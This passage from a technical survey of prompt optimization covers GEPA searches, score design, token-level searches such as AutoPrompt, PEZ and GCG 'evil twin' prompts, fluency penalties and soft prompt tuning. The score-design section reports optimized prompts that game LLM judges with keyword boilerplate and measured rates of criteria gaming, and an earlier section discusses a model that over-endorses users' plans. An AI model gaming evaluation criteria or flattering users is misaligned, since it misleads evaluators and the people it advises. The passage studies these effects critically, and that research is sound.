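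This looks like the stall described above. Nobody has written down when people endorse an advice-seeker's actions, and the examples show it only case by case. But several other explanations also fit the result.

The score may have been the problem, because matching labels one question at a time doesn't reward the right overall rate of endorsement. Suppose the human responses endorse the user 51.3% of the time and the model's stance is unrelated to the question. A model that endorses 82.6% of the time then matches the human label on 50.8% of questions, while one that endorses at the human rate matches on 50.0%. The judge also has labels for implicit endorsement and neutrality. If those count toward a match, the same calculation with the paper's held-out figures gives a match rate of about 47% for the unmodified model and about 35% for a model with the human mix of labels. Only an instruction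 that helped Qwen predict *which* people to endorse could have raised the score by much.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also tried a score for the overall rate, $1 - |\hat{p} - 0.513|$, where $\hat{p}$ is the model's endorsement rate over the whole training pool. That search stopped after ten proposals, none of which was an improvement, so the per-question score can't be the whole explanation. However, a single number for the pool gives the proposer no information about which responses to change. If every question receives that same number, the Pareto front also has no differences between questions to preserve.

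The budget also allowed few full tests. Scoring one instruction on 1,000 selection questions uses an eighth of it, leaving enough for at most seven more full tests after the starting instruction's. A minibatch of three is a poor filter when each score is 0 or 1. If a revision and its parent each match half the time, independently, the revision scores higher by chance about 34% of the time, and each such revision then uses another 1,000 responses.

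Qwen3-8B may also be hard to steer with any prompt. Putting five human responses in the context left its endorsement rate at 84.0%, and *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) describes how models more generally become harder to steer through context after post-training. But a handwritten request to consider the other people affected lowered the rate to 68.1%. The confidence intervals overlap because few responses took an explicit stance, but the same request reduced endorsement of plainly harmful plans from 52.3% to 12.7%. So the search probably missed useful instructions.

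A weight-training baseline casts the most doubt on the missing-words explanation, because it didn't need to put the behavior into words. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained Qwen's weights to prefer responses whose labels matched the human ones. The model fit its training data perfectly, but its endorsement rate on new questions was 89.4%, slightly higher than before training. They note that the human responses came from non-experts whose individual judgments aren't reliable examples of good advice. If weight training can't learn the behavior from these labels, any prompt search would probably fail too. The prompt search may still have stalled because it lacked a description of the behavior, but this experiment can't show that. A cleaner test would use consistent examples of a behavior that another method can already learn.

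### Building a score from examples alone

An editor who has only paragraphs must also decide what $f$ measures. Each of the three practical choices can give a high score to the wrong instruction.

The first is the likelihood of the target outputs, which Zhou and colleagues tried as an alternative to counting correct answers. The score is the log-likelihood, so the search needs a model that provides the probability of text it did not write. Likelihood works well when the target is a rate. In the endorsement example, if the model's only choice were whether to endorse, endorsing 51.3% of the time would give an average log-probability of −0.69, and endorsing 82.6% of the time would give −0.95.

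But an instruction can also increase the likelihood by revealing the content. Suppose a 100-token restaurant review contains ten food words. An instruction to write about food that raises the probability of each from 0.01 to 0.05 adds $10\ln 5 \approx 16.1$ to the log-probability. An instruction that captures the style and makes each of the other 90 tokens 10% more probable adds only $90\ln 1.1 \approx 8.6$. The topic instruction scores higher, even though it doesn't describe the style. Including detailed notes in each input reduces the problem, because the food words are then more probable even without the topic instruction.

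The second choice is a classifier trained to tell the target paragraphs from the model's ordinary ones. The search generates new paragraphs under each instruction and scores the instruction by the probability the classifier gives that they are target paragraphs. This measures what the model writes, but the classifier may have learned any difference between the two sets. If the target paragraphs are shorter, "write less" may score best. The ordinary paragraphs should therefore match the target ones in length and subject. Even then, the search can produce text unlike anything in the classifier's training data, and the classifier's probabilities are unreliable for such text.

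The third is a judge, a language model that sees several real paragraphs and rates how well a new one fits with them. It needs no training and can comment on what seems wrong, which gives GEPA feedback for revising the prompt. However, the search may exploit the judge's biases. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge that gave too much weight to certain keywords, so the optimizer rewrote the prompt to make every answer begin with boilerplate full of them. Careful tuning of the judge may not prevent this. The same paper's judge agreed with human labels 80% of the time on the 15 cases used to tune it, but only 51.9% on the full set of 54. A judge shown real paragraphs can also be fooled by a new one that copies their phrases.

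Such exploits are common. *PrefPO* (2026) had a model check whether optimized prompts tried to game the task's criteria. It flagged 86% of the prompts from TextGrad, another optimizer that works through written criticism, and 37% of those from PrefPO's own method, compared with 12.8% of the original prompts. A judge's scores may also vary from one call to the next, which makes the choice of winner depend more on luck. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) warns of this for its own winner, chosen on 24 tasks. Reading the winning instruction will reveal crude tricks like the boilerplate, but *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that the effects of small wording changes can be hard to predict.

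If the target is a frequency, the score has to be computed over a set of outputs. *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (2026) uses $-(\hat{q} - q^{*})^2$, where $\hat{q}$ is the observed share of some outcome and $q^{*}$ is the desired share. *General Social Agents* (2025) fits prompts so that the model's whole distribution of responses is close to one observed in people. A model can satisfy a frequency score by choosing outcomes at random at the desired rate, so individual outputs need a second score.

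The held-out test should use a different score from the one that guided the search. If a classifier chose the instruction, readers can check the style by trying to pick the real paragraph out of a pair. Text that scored well with the classifier without matching the style is unlikely to fool them in the same way. The editor can also keep some paragraphs in the prompt beside the instruction, as MIPRO does, so that the examples convey what the instruction leaves out. The likelihood score allows a search without a proposer, because its gradient indicates which tokens to change, though the result may not make sense to a reader.

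## Searching token by token, and the cost of readability

A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about $10^{45}$ different ten-token prompts. Changing just one token of an existing prompt allows about 320,000 variants, too many to test at every step. A search can use the gradient of the loss to choose which ones to test. The gradient gives the rate at which the loss would change if each number in a token's embedding changed slightly, and one backward pass through the model computes it for every token in the prompt. The search can then estimate how each possible swap would change the loss and run the model only on the most promising ones.

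### One step of the search

Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), in *AutoPrompt*, used this idea to fit prompts for classification. Let $e_{\text{old}}$ be the embedding of the token now at some position, $e_{\text{new}}$ the embedding of a possible replacement, and $g$ the gradient of the loss with respect to $e_{\text{old}}$. The estimated change in the loss is

$$\Delta \approx g\cdot(e_{\text{new}} - e_{\text{old}})$$

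Each step then goes as follows.

1. Compute $g$ for one position on a batch of fitting examples.
2. Estimate the change for every token in the vocabulary and keep the $k$ tokens with the lowest estimates. Shin and colleagues leave out $g\cdot e_{\text{old}}$, which is the same for every candidate and so can't affect the ranking.
3. Put each of the $k$ candidates into the prompt and compute its exact loss on a separate batch.
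4. Keep the candidate with the lowest exact loss and repeat.

After each round, AutoPrompt also scores the prompt on selection examples, and it returns the best prompt from the whole search.

Here is one step with embeddings of only two numbers. Let $g = (0.5, -1)$ and $e_{\text{old}} = (1, 0)$, with a current loss of 2.0. The candidate $(0, 1)$ differs from the old embedding by $(-1, 1)$, so its predicted change is $0.5\cdot(-1) + (-1)\cdot 1 = -1.5$. The same calculation gives −1 for $(1, 1)$ and −0.5 for $(0, 0)$. These predictions would be exact if the loss had the same slope everywhere. Suppose instead that it curves upward, so that the true change exceeds the prediction by 0.6 times the squared distance between the two embeddings:

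| Candidate | Predicted change | Squared distance | Exact change | Exact loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | −1.5 | 2 | −0.3 | 1.7 |
| (1, 1) | −1.0 | 1 | −0.4 | 1.6 |
| (0, 0) | −0.5 | 1 | +0.1 | 2.1 |

The candidate with the best predicted change, $(0, 1)$, does worse than $(1, 1)$ because it is farther from the old token, so the slope at the old token predicts its effect less accurately. The third candidate would make the prompt worse, although its predicted change is negative. In a real model the error follows no such simple formula, so the search tests several candidates (10 or 100 in AutoPrompt's sentiment experiments) instead of trusting the first.

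Shin and colleagues worked with models that fill in blanks. In SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, the model reads a sentence, the prompt and a blank, and the words it predicts for the blank determine whether the sentence is labeled positive or negative. With a handwritten prompt, "this movie was", RoBERTa labeled 85.2% of test sentences correctly. With the best prompt from the search, "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally", it labeled 91.4% correctly. For the smaller BERT, accuracy rose from 63.2% to 82.3%. Part of the improvement may come from the answer words, since AutoPrompt also selected which words counted as positive or negative, while the handwritten version used "fantastic" and "terrible".

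For a house style, the same procedure would lower the negative log-likelihood of the editor's paragraphs. With 100 candidates and batches of 16 paragraphs, one step requires 1,600 paragraph scores, close to the total number of runs in the GEPA search with the fewest runs. The two counts aren't directly comparable, because a model can score an existing paragraph in one pass but needs a pass for every token to write a new one.

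### Rounding instead of testing, and rewards instead of gradients

Most of AutoPrompt's computation goes into the exact tests. *Hard Prompts Made Easy* (Wen, Jain and colleagues, 2023) avoids them with a method called PEZ, which keeps a continuous vector for each position in the prompt. At each step, PEZ rounds every vector to the nearest real token's embedding, computes the gradient there, and uses it to update the unrounded vector. After the last step, it rounds once more and returns the tokens.

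Keeping the unrounded copy prevents the search from getting stuck. Suppose embeddings are single numbers, two tokens sit at 0 and 1, and each gradient step moves a vector 0.2 toward 1. A search that starts at 0 and continues from the rounded value goes back to 0 after every step. The unrounded copy moves to 0.2, 0.4 and then 0.6, where the nearest token becomes the one at 1. Wen and colleagues took this trick from work on neural networks whose weights can have only a few values. Earlier research had found that rounding only at the end doesn't work well either, since a trained soft prompt loses much of its effect when each vector is replaced by the nearest token.

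The main PEZ experiments fit prompts to pictures. The loss is computed with CLIP, a model that maps images and text into one space, and falls as the prompt's vector gets closer to the picture's. An image generator then draws from the prompt, and a separate model measures how similar the new picture is to the original. On a set of web images, PEZ's eight-token prompts scored 0.697. CLIP Interrogator, which combines an automatic caption with phrases from a large collection, scored 0.707 with about 77 tokens but only 0.539 with eight. PEZ's prompts mix gibberish with informative words, such as "milkyway" and "campfire" for a picture of both.

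Wen and colleagues also gave PEZ several pictures in one style and obtained a prompt that carried the style over to other subjects. This is the editor's problem with pictures instead of text, and it is easier because CLIP can compare a prompt directly with what it should produce. A language model's prompt usually doesn't resemble the response it elicits, so fitting one requires running the model.

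When a model's gradients are unavailable, the search can use scores alone. *RLPrompt* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2022) attaches a small trainable network to a frozen language model and trains it to write prompts. Each prompt runs on the task model and receives a reward, and reinforcement learning makes prompts with high rewards more likely. With 16 examples per class on seven classification datasets, five-token prompts from RLPrompt averaged 75.8% accuracy. Putting examples in the prompt gave 72.2%, handwritten prompts 68.6%, and AutoPrompt 56.7%. AutoPrompt's advantage over handwritten prompts evidently didn't hold with so few examples.

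A reward can also score free text. Deng and colleagues optimized prompts for GPT-2 models to rewrite negative reviews as positive ones. The reward was the sum of a style score and a content-preservation score, and training required no pairs of negative and positive reviews. For the largest model, GPT-2-xl, a combined measure of style, content and fluency rose from 53.4 with handwritten prompts to 61.4 with learned ones. One learned prompt was "Parameters Comparison )=( Compare either". For every method compared, the model wrote 32 versions of each review and only the one with the highest reward was evaluated, so the results depend on this selection as well as on the prompt.

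### Unreadable copies of readable prompts

All three searches found gibberish that worked. Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, asked how common such strings are, and whether an ordinary prompt usually has an unreadable equivalent. They started from a readable prompt $p^*$, had a model write 100 documents in response to it, and searched for another prompt $p$ that would lead to similar documents. The distance between the two prompts is the KL divergence between the distributions over documents that they produce:

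$$d_{\text{KL}}(p^*\,\|\,p) = \mathbb{E}_{d\sim P(\cdot\mid p^*)}\big[\log P(d\mid p^*) - \log P(d\mid p)\big]$$

This version of the divergence covers whole documents and isn't divided by their length. The first term doesn't depend on $p$, so the search can ignore it and minimize $-\sum_i \log P(d_i\mid p)$, the negative log-likelihood of the documents. The search therefore uses only the examples, as it would for a house style. The original prompt serves only to produce the examples and to grade the result.

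To choose tokens they used Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a relative of AutoPrompt. GCG finds promising replacements at every position, draws some of the possible swaps at random, and keeps the one with the lowest exact loss. For comparison, GPT-4 read the documents and guessed what the prompt had been, much as the proposer does in APE. The search could start from arbitrary tokens or from one of GPT-4's guesses. The table shows how often each method came closer to the original than two of the others, over 100 everyday instructions for Vicuna-7B:

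| Method | Closer than GPT-4's guess | Closer than plain search from a guess |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's guess | – | 8.5% |
| Search from arbitrary tokens | 54% | 10% |
| Search from a guess | 92% | – |
| The same, with a fluency penalty | 81% | 30% |
| The same, with a restricted vocabulary | 94% | 56% |

For "Name two ways to aerate soil", GPT-4 suggested "How can I aerate soil in my garden?", at a divergence of 19.4. The search found "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno", at 3.7. A divergence of 3.7 means that a typical document is about $e^{3.7}\approx 40$ times more probable under the original prompt than under the copy. The factor is about 270 million for GPT-4's version. The garbled prompt is unreadable as a sentence, but a good part of it can be decoded. It did better partly because it kept the "two" (*két* in Hungarian) that GPT-4's version had dropped.

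The match has limits, and some searches failed. For the sentence "I started eating healthier", starting the search from GPT-4's guess reduced the divergence only from 41.8 to 23.9.

Many of these prompts also worked on other models. Melamed and colleagues ran 100 prompts optimized for Vicuna-7B on a range of open and commercial models, and GPT-4 rated whether each response answered the original request. Gemini Pro's responses got the top rating for 75 prompts, Vicuna-7B's for 71, GPT-4's for 62 and Claude 3 Haiku's for 36. A stronger model might infer the request from the original words that remain in the prompt, which would explain how Gemini Pro scored higher than Vicuna-7B. The rating is also less strict than the divergence, because a response can answer the request without resembling the original documents.

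Results on transfer between small and large models seem to conflict, though the studies measured different things. In the Pythia family, prompts fitted to a large model held up well on smaller ones, but prompts fitted to a small model did much worse on larger ones. Prompts fitted to the smallest model had an average divergence of 13.3 on that model and 28.5 on the 6.9-billion-parameter model. Deng and colleagues instead found that prompts from small models did as well or better on large ones. A large model may classify more accurately even with a poorly fitting prompt, whereas divergence compares the prompt with the original on the same model, so greater general ability does not in itself lower it.

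Melamed and colleagues mention imitating someone's writing as a possible use, but they didn't test it. A user could fit a prompt to a collection of emails and their topics, then add a new topic to get an email in the same style. Their experiments are easier than this in one respect, because the model wrote the target documents itself in response to a short prompt. An editor's paragraphs may call for a style that no short prompt, readable or not, elicits.

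### What the odd tokens do

Melamed and colleagues tested whether the readable words in a garbled prompt account for all of its effect. They replaced the token in each of the first six positions, one at a time, with a marker for unknown text. This generally changed the responses more for optimized prompts than for ordinary ones, so tokens that look like noise can affect what the model writes.

For some models, word order mattered less in the optimized prompts than in ordinary language. Shuffling hurt nearly all the optimized prompts for Pythia and Phi-2 less than it hurt the originals. There was no clear difference for Vicuna, and for Mistral the optimized prompts were usually more sensitive to shuffling than the originals.

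In *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) later ran the same kind of search on 17 open models of up to three billion parameters, and on a small model they trained on children's stories with whole words as tokens. They deleted each token in turn and measured the divergence from the full prompt. Unlike in the earlier work, one token usually had by far the largest effect, and most of the others had very little. In one prompt that replaced a sentence about a boy named Tom, deleting the final period caused a divergence of 16.2, while deleting the next most influential token, "Bee", caused a divergence of only 2.8.

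The most influential token was most often a punctuation mark, typically near the end. Among the rest, nouns were the most common. Ordinary prompts followed a similar pattern, so relying on final punctuation isn't unique to gibberish prompts. The earlier test may have missed much of this effect because it covered only the first six positions. Deleting a token also differs from replacing it, because replacing it gives the model a new token to process.

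Optimized prompts differ more clearly from natural language in which tokens they use. Their tokens tend to be rare in the training data and spread more evenly over the vocabulary. One possible reason is that a model has had little training on rare tokens, so their embeddings give the search a stronger signal. If so, the gradient favors these tokens partly because of how the model learned its embeddings, rather than because they express the target especially well.

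Melamed and colleagues trained simple classifiers on a few numbers from the last token's activation at each layer, and these classifiers could tell optimized prompts from natural ones with high accuracy. Setting those numbers to zero changed the model's predictions, but in most layers it affected optimized prompts about as much as natural ones. The two kinds of prompt therefore produce different activations, but these results don't show that optimized prompts depend on the difference.

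They also converted each layer's activation into a prediction of the next token and compared these predictions for an optimized prompt and its original. In instruction-tuned models, which are further trained to follow requests, the predictions were similar in the early layers, diverged in the middle, and converged sharply in the last few. In models without that training, the predictions already differed more in the early layers but converged in the same way. So two prompts can lead to similar text through different activations, and a prompt that reproduces a steered model's responses may not reproduce its activations at the layer where steering is applied.

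### Adding readability to the score

The usual remedy for gibberish is to reward the prompt itself for being probable text. With weight $\gamma$ on this *fluency penalty*, the loss for a prompt $\rho$ becomes

$$\mathcal{L}(\rho) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(y_i\mid x_i,\rho)\;-\;\gamma\log P(\rho)$$

In the "evil twins" experiments, which had no separate inputs, Melamed and colleagues set the weight $\gamma$ to 0.05. The prompts became more fluent and contained fewer strange tokens, but plain search came closer to the original 70% of the time. Weights from 0.01 to 1 showed the same trade-off. Each search began from one of five GPT-4 guesses drawn at random, so the starting points differed between conditions, but this should mostly even out over 100 prompts.

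Restricting the vocabulary to tokens that occur in English text removed about 15,000 of the 32,000 tokens. The restricted search came closer to the original slightly more often than the unrestricted one, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. Strange characters therefore seem unnecessary for a good match, but text made of English tokens can still be unreadable. For a request to compare active and regular listening, the restricted search produced "dess DISifferent doesactive listeningouv from regularLE catalog".

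RLPrompt offers stronger evidence that making prompts readable makes them less effective. When Deng and colleagues restricted their network to tokens that would make a fluent prompt, the prompts' perplexity fell from about 254,000 to 82. A perplexity of 82 means that the tokens are, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among 82 equally likely ones. One prompt for making reviews positive became "I love my life (". The score for preserving content dropped from 72.1 to 52.4, and overall performance was also much lower.

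FluentPrompt is the main counterexample. Shi, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Human Readable Prompt Tuning*, combine a fluency term with random noise. After each gradient step, FluentPrompt adds some noise to the prompt's vectors, less as the search goes on, and rounds them to real tokens. The noise yields many different prompts instead of one. On GPT-2 large, these were the averages for ten-token prompts:

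| Dataset | Accuracy without fluency term | Accuracy with it | Log-perplexity without | Log-perplexity with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 87.55 | 88.86 | 13.75 | 9.86 |
| Amazon reviews | 75.31 | 86.37 | 14.32 | 10.44 |
| News topics | 74.56 | 76.43 | 15.04 | 10.13 |

Fluency rose along with accuracy on all three datasets. This comparison may favor the fluency term, because Shi and colleagues tried five weights for it and reported the best one, while the search without it had no weight to tune. The average prompt was also far from readable, with a log-perplexity of 9.86, or a perplexity of about 19,000 if the logarithm is natural. The most readable examples are shorter, such as *Kubrick, "The Shining*, which has five tokens, a perplexity of 13.1 and an accuracy of 87.5% on film reviews.

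A reader can't tell what the task is even from that prompt. None of the prompts Shi and colleagues found stated the task, which they suggest may be because GPT-2 wasn't trained to follow instructions. Their best prompts shared a topic with the data and made the model less biased toward one label before it read the input. A negative word such as "disappointing" can help because it offsets a tendency to answer "positive". An editor given a similar prompt for a house style, perhaps a magazine's name and a line of dialogue, could read it but wouldn't know which features of the style it captured or how to change one.

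### Sampling prompts instead of optimizing them

Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026), in *BayesPrompt*, argue that gibberish results from asking the wrong question. Very many strings make a given answer $a$ probable, and most of them aren't language, so a search that considers only $p(a\mid\rho)$ will almost always find one that isn't. They apply Bayes' rule:

$$p(\rho\mid a)\;\propto\; p(a\mid\rho)\,p(\rho)$$

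The second factor is the prior, the probability of the prompt as ordinary text. Suppose a readable prompt has $\log p(a\mid\rho) = -3$ and $\log p(\rho) = -30$, and a garbled one has −1 and −90. A search that maximized only $\log p(a\mid\rho)$ would choose the garbled prompt. Adding the logs gives −33 for the readable prompt and −91 for the garbled one, so the readable prompt is far more probable when the prior is included.

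BayesPrompt draws samples from this distribution with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. At each step it proposes to replace, insert or delete a token. If $\pi(\rho) = p(a\mid\rho)\,p(\rho)$, and $Q(\rho'\mid\rho)$ is the probability of proposing $\rho'$ from $\rho$, then it accepts the proposal with probability

$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{\pi(\rho')\,Q(\rho\mid\rho')}{\pi(\rho)\,Q(\rho'\mid\rho)}\right)$$

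The search usually accepts a better prompt and sometimes accepts a worse one, so it can pass through a weak prompt to reach a better one. It starts from a question written by a reverse model, which Nando Tezoh and colleagues trained on question-answer pairs with the tokens in reverse order so that it could generate a question from an answer.

The test used 371 factual questions and a one-billion-parameter version of Llama. BayesPrompt's questions were the most fluent, and a language-model judge rated them the most plausible match for the answer in 329 cases. But the judge's criteria also included naturalness and non-English characters, which favors readable prompts regardless of how well they fit the answer. Measured by the probability of the answer, BayesPrompt's questions fit slightly worse than the original questions, and plain GCG's fit better than both. The paper's claim of improvement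 holds for the balance between fluency and fit, but not for fit alone.

The starting point accounts for part of this gain. When GCG used a fluency term and started from the reverse model's question, it came close to BayesPrompt on both measures, though its fit was a little worse than from a random start. The sampled questions can also be readable and lead to the right answer but misrepresent the original question. For the answer "Roger Federer", the original question asked about Wimbledon singles titles, while BayesPrompt produced one about a "best men's player award in 2018".

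The argument about the prior also weakens as examples accumulate. With $N$ examples, the log of the posterior is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(y_i\mid x_i,\rho) + \log p(\rho) + \text{constant}$$

The sum grows with $N$, while the prior stays the same. Take the readable and garbled prompts above, which differ by 60 in $\log p(\rho)$, and suppose the editor has 120 paragraphs of 100 tokens each. If the garbled prompt makes every token 1% more probable, it gains $12{,}000\ln 1.01 \approx 119$, which exceeds 60, so it has the higher posterior probability. To keep the prompt readable, the editor would have to give the prior more weight than Bayes' rule does, which amounts to choosing a fluency penalty by hand.

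Melamed and colleagues had already included the prior term $\log p(\rho)$ in their evil-twins experiments. Dividing the log-posterior by 100 documents would give this term a weight of 0.01. They used 0.05, and their prompts were still garbled, so a missing prior can't be the whole explanation for gibberish.

### Does the trade-off come from the problem or the search?

Readable prompts are a subset of all prompts, so the best readable prompt can't have a lower loss on the fitting examples than the best prompt overall. The two losses may be equal, and the subset relation doesn't determine the size of any difference. On new examples, the readable prompt could have the lower loss, since it may be less likely to have fitted chance patterns in the data.

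The evil-twins results show that a search can create a trade-off between readability and match even when a readable prompt matches perfectly. The original prompt, a plain English sentence, has a divergence of exactly zero, which no other prompt can beat. The search failed to find it, and every garbled prompt it returned was a worse match. When the fluency penalty made the match worse, a lack of well-matched readable prompts can't have been the reason. A penalty that favors fluent text should have moved the search toward the original.

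The most likely explanation is that GCG changes one token at a time. To get from "two ways" to "several methods", it must pass through "several ways" or "two methods", which are both fluent. Most rewordings have no fluent intermediate step. Changing "How can I aerate soil" into "Name two ways to aerate soil" one token at a time produces a series of broken sentences, and a fluency penalty raises the loss of each. The search then stops early, at a prompt that is neither fluent nor accurate. Melamed and colleagues suggest trying searches that insert and delete several tokens at once.

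RLPrompt's loss of performance is open to a similar objection. Its fluent prompts scored 52.4 for preserving content, but the handwritten prompts, which are also readable, averaged 64.2. The constrained search therefore missed readable prompts that preserve content better, perhaps because it could use only five tokens.

Other searches have found no conflict between readability and effectiveness. *GFlowPO* (2026) fits a generative network to task examples and uses it to write whole prompts. It reports that these prompts read as instructions and spell out rules that the handwritten versions left implicit. *ADAPT* (2026) searches for text that strongly activates a chosen feature inside a model. With plain GCG and no fluency constraint, prompts that produced stronger activation also tended to be easier to interpret (correlation 0.645), and a hybrid search produced even more interpretable prompts.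 In that setting, a better search would improve both activation and interpretability.

None of these experiments uses a target that lacks an adequate description. The evil-twins documents were generated from an English prompt, and the tasks in *GFlowPO* have rules that someone can write down. For a house style, there may be no readable prompt that fits about as well as an unreadable one, and then requiring readability would worsen the fit however good the search was. Readable instructions also only work well on a model that has learned to follow instructions, which the GPT-2 models in the 2022 studies had not.

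An editor should start the token search from the best instruction that GEPA or a similar method has found, because starting from a readable guess improved both fit and fluency in these experiments, except that penalized GCG lost a little fit. Limiting the vocabulary to ordinary English seems to do little harm. The editor can then compare the starting instruction with the optimized prompt on held-out paragraphs to see how much the unreadable tokens add. If a garbled prompt does best, that wouldn't show that the style can't be described, since the same kind of search returned gibberish for a request to name two ways to aerate soil.

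## Training a soft prompt on the examples

A token search can only move from one vocabulary embedding to another. In the two-number example above, the best token lowered the loss from 2.0 to 1.6. The loss reaches its minimum of 1.48 near (0.58, 0.83), but no candidate token lies there. A soft prompt can reach that point because its vectors can take any value. Gradient descent adjusts them directly to lower the loss, without testing candidates.

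Every hard prompt is also a possible soft prompt, since its tokens enter the model as vectors. The best soft prompt of a given length therefore fits the training examples at least as well as the best hard prompt of that length. However, training may not find that soft prompt, and it may do worse than the hard prompt on held-out examples.

### From prefix tuning to prompt tuning

In *Prefix-Tuning*, Li and Liang (2021) wanted GPT-2 to turn a table of facts about a restaurant into a sentence, but English instructions failed in their first trials. Instead, they put extra positions in front of the input and trained the activations at those positions in every layer, leaving the model's weights unchanged. Later tokens attend to this prefix as they would to ordinary text. Training the prefix directly was unstable, so they trained a large feedforward network to generate it from a smaller matrix,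 which was also trained, and afterward kept only the prefix. The prefix contained 0.1% as many numbers as the model has weights. It scored 69.7 on BLEU, which measures overlap with reference texts, compared with 68.2 for training all of the model's weights.

*Prompt tuning* is simpler because it trains only the vectors at the input, and the model computes the activations above them as usual. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, tested it with T5 models on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks. Prompt tuning scored lower than training all the weights on small models but matched it at 11 billion parameters. Lester and colleagues reported scores on the same development sets they used to decide when to stop training, so the scores are probably a little high.

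Li and Liang had also tried input-only vectors and found them much weaker. With ten vectors, BLEU dropped from 69.7 to 62.2. Model size could explain why the two results differ, since GPT-2 was far smaller than the largest T5.

### The procedure

For $k$ vectors of width $d$, stacked in a matrix $P$, prompt tuning looks for

$$P^{*} = \arg\min_{P\in\mathbb{R}^{k\times d}}\ -\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(y_i\mid [P;\,x_i])$$

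where $[P;\,x_i]$ is the input with the vectors in front. The steps are as follows.

1. Freeze the model's weights.
2. Choose $k$ starting vectors and a fixed place for them in the input.
3. Run the model on a batch of fitting examples and compute the loss on the output tokens.
4. Backpropagate the loss through the frozen layers to the $k$ vectors, and update only those.
5. At intervals, save the vectors and score them on the selection examples.
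6. When that score stops improving, keep the best saved version and compute its held-out score once.

In their experiments with 50 to 500 training examples, Li and Liang used a selection set 30% the size of the training set. The editor's ratio is similar, with 40 selection paragraphs for 120 fitting paragraphs.

Training so few numbers does not cut training time proportionally, because step 4 still has to go through every layer. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (Park, Ramamurthi and Terry, 2025) compared training a single input vector for Mistral 7B with LoRA, a light form of weight training. LoRA trained 832 times as many numbers, but each pass through the data took only about 60% longer. A mean-difference steering vector takes less compute than either, since it needs no backpropagation.

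Keeping the model frozen may also improve its results on new subjects, which matters to an editor whose paragraphs are mostly restaurant reviews. Li and Liang tested GPT-2 on one table-to-text dataset, using categories absent from training. BLEU fell from 64.2 on familiar categories to 27.7 on new ones with full weight training, and from 62.9 to 45.6 with a prefix. Lester and colleagues trained on questions about Wikipedia articles and tested on textbook questions, where prompt tuning beat weight training by 12.5 points. Neither study included a many-shot prompt in this comparison.

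### Choosing the settings

The starting vectors can greatly affect how well training works. Lester and colleagues found that starting from real tokens worked better than starting from random numbers on small models, but that the difference disappeared at 11 billion parameters. The starting vectors can still matter for a large model when examples are few. In *Context Tuning for In-Context Optimization*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) trained 32 vectors for Llama 3-8B on ten examples per reasoning task. Accuracy was 34.4% when the vectors started as random numbers and 50.8% when they started as the embeddings of randomly chosen tokens.

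Papers differ on which tokens the prompt should start from. Lester and colleagues got their best results with the names of the categories to predict, but a house style has no such names. *Improving Complex Reasoning with Dynamic Prompt Corruption* starts the prompts for two of its models from the text of one worked training example, while *The Geometry of Prompting* (2025) repeats the embedding of the word "Category". For models that read both images and text, *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) recommends the embedding of a space. Starting from meaningful text changes the model's behavior immediately, and training may first have to undo the damage, while a space leaves the behavior unchanged. The editor can try both a neutral start, such as a space, and a paragraph from the file, then compare the results on the selection examples.

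Lester and colleagues tried soft prompts of 1 to 150 vectors. Most models needed more than one vector, but going beyond 20 added little, and the largest model did well with one. Li and Liang's input-only vectors showed a similar pattern on GPT-2, with BLEU scores of 48.1 for one vector, 62.2 for ten and 61.9 for twenty.

Learning rates vary far more, from 0.3 in Lester and colleagues' experiments to 0.0001 in Park and colleagues'. Both studies' optimizers move each number by roughly the learning rate at every step, so a suitable rate depends on the size of the model's embeddings and the number of steps. At a rate of 0.0001, a hundred steps can move each number by about 0.01. If all 4,096 numbers in a vector move that far, the vector moves by $0.01\sqrt{4096} = 0.64$.

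A vector can also grow much longer than any real token's embedding. Hewitt and colleagues saw this when they trained new words for Gemma, so in some runs they added a penalty of $0.1\max(\|e\| - 1,\,0)$, which is zero until the vector's length exceeds 1. They measured how much of the gap to the examples each new word closed, with 100% being an exact match. Over five concepts, the penalty raised the average from 94% to 106%, which is no closer to the examples. Most of the increase came from the concept of overusing "like", which rose from 62% to 116%. For requests that combined two new words, the penalty lowered the average from 76% to 54%. *Scaled Prompt-Tuning for Few-Shot Natural Language Generation* (2023) instead trains a scaling factor for each vector, to bring the soft prompt closer to ordinary input embeddings.

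The vectors usually go before the input. When Li and Liang put their trained activations between the input and the output instead, BLEU fell from 69.7 to between 66.7 and 67.9. They suggest that vectors before the input can affect both how the model processes the input and what it writes, while vectors after the input can affect only what it writes.

### What the vectors take up

Suppose a model has 32 layers and a width of 4,096, and stores each number in 16 bits.

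| What to store | Numbers | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vector for one layer | 4,096 | 8 KiB |
| One soft token | 4,096 | 8 KiB |
| Soft prompt of 20 vectors | 81,920 | 160 KiB |
| Steering vectors for all 32 layers | 131,072 | 256 KiB |
| Prefix of 20 positions | 5,242,880 | 10 MiB |

The prefix is larger because each position needs a key vector and a value vector at every layer. The key helps determine how much attention the position receives, and the value is the information that attention passes on. Some models use smaller keys and values. In Llama 3-8B, a prefix position takes 65,536 numbers, a quarter of the figure used to calculate the table.

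A soft token and a one-layer steering vector are the same size, but the soft token enters at one position before the first layer, while the steering vector usually shifts many positions at a later layer. A prompt's storage size is also a poor guide to how much of the style it captures. Twenty tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 take only about 38 bytes, but they can completely change what a model writes.

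At run time, a 20-vector soft prompt takes about as much compute as 20 ordinary tokens. A many-shot prompt containing the editor's 120 paragraphs, at 100 tokens each, would need 12,000 tokens.

### Starting from the examples themselves

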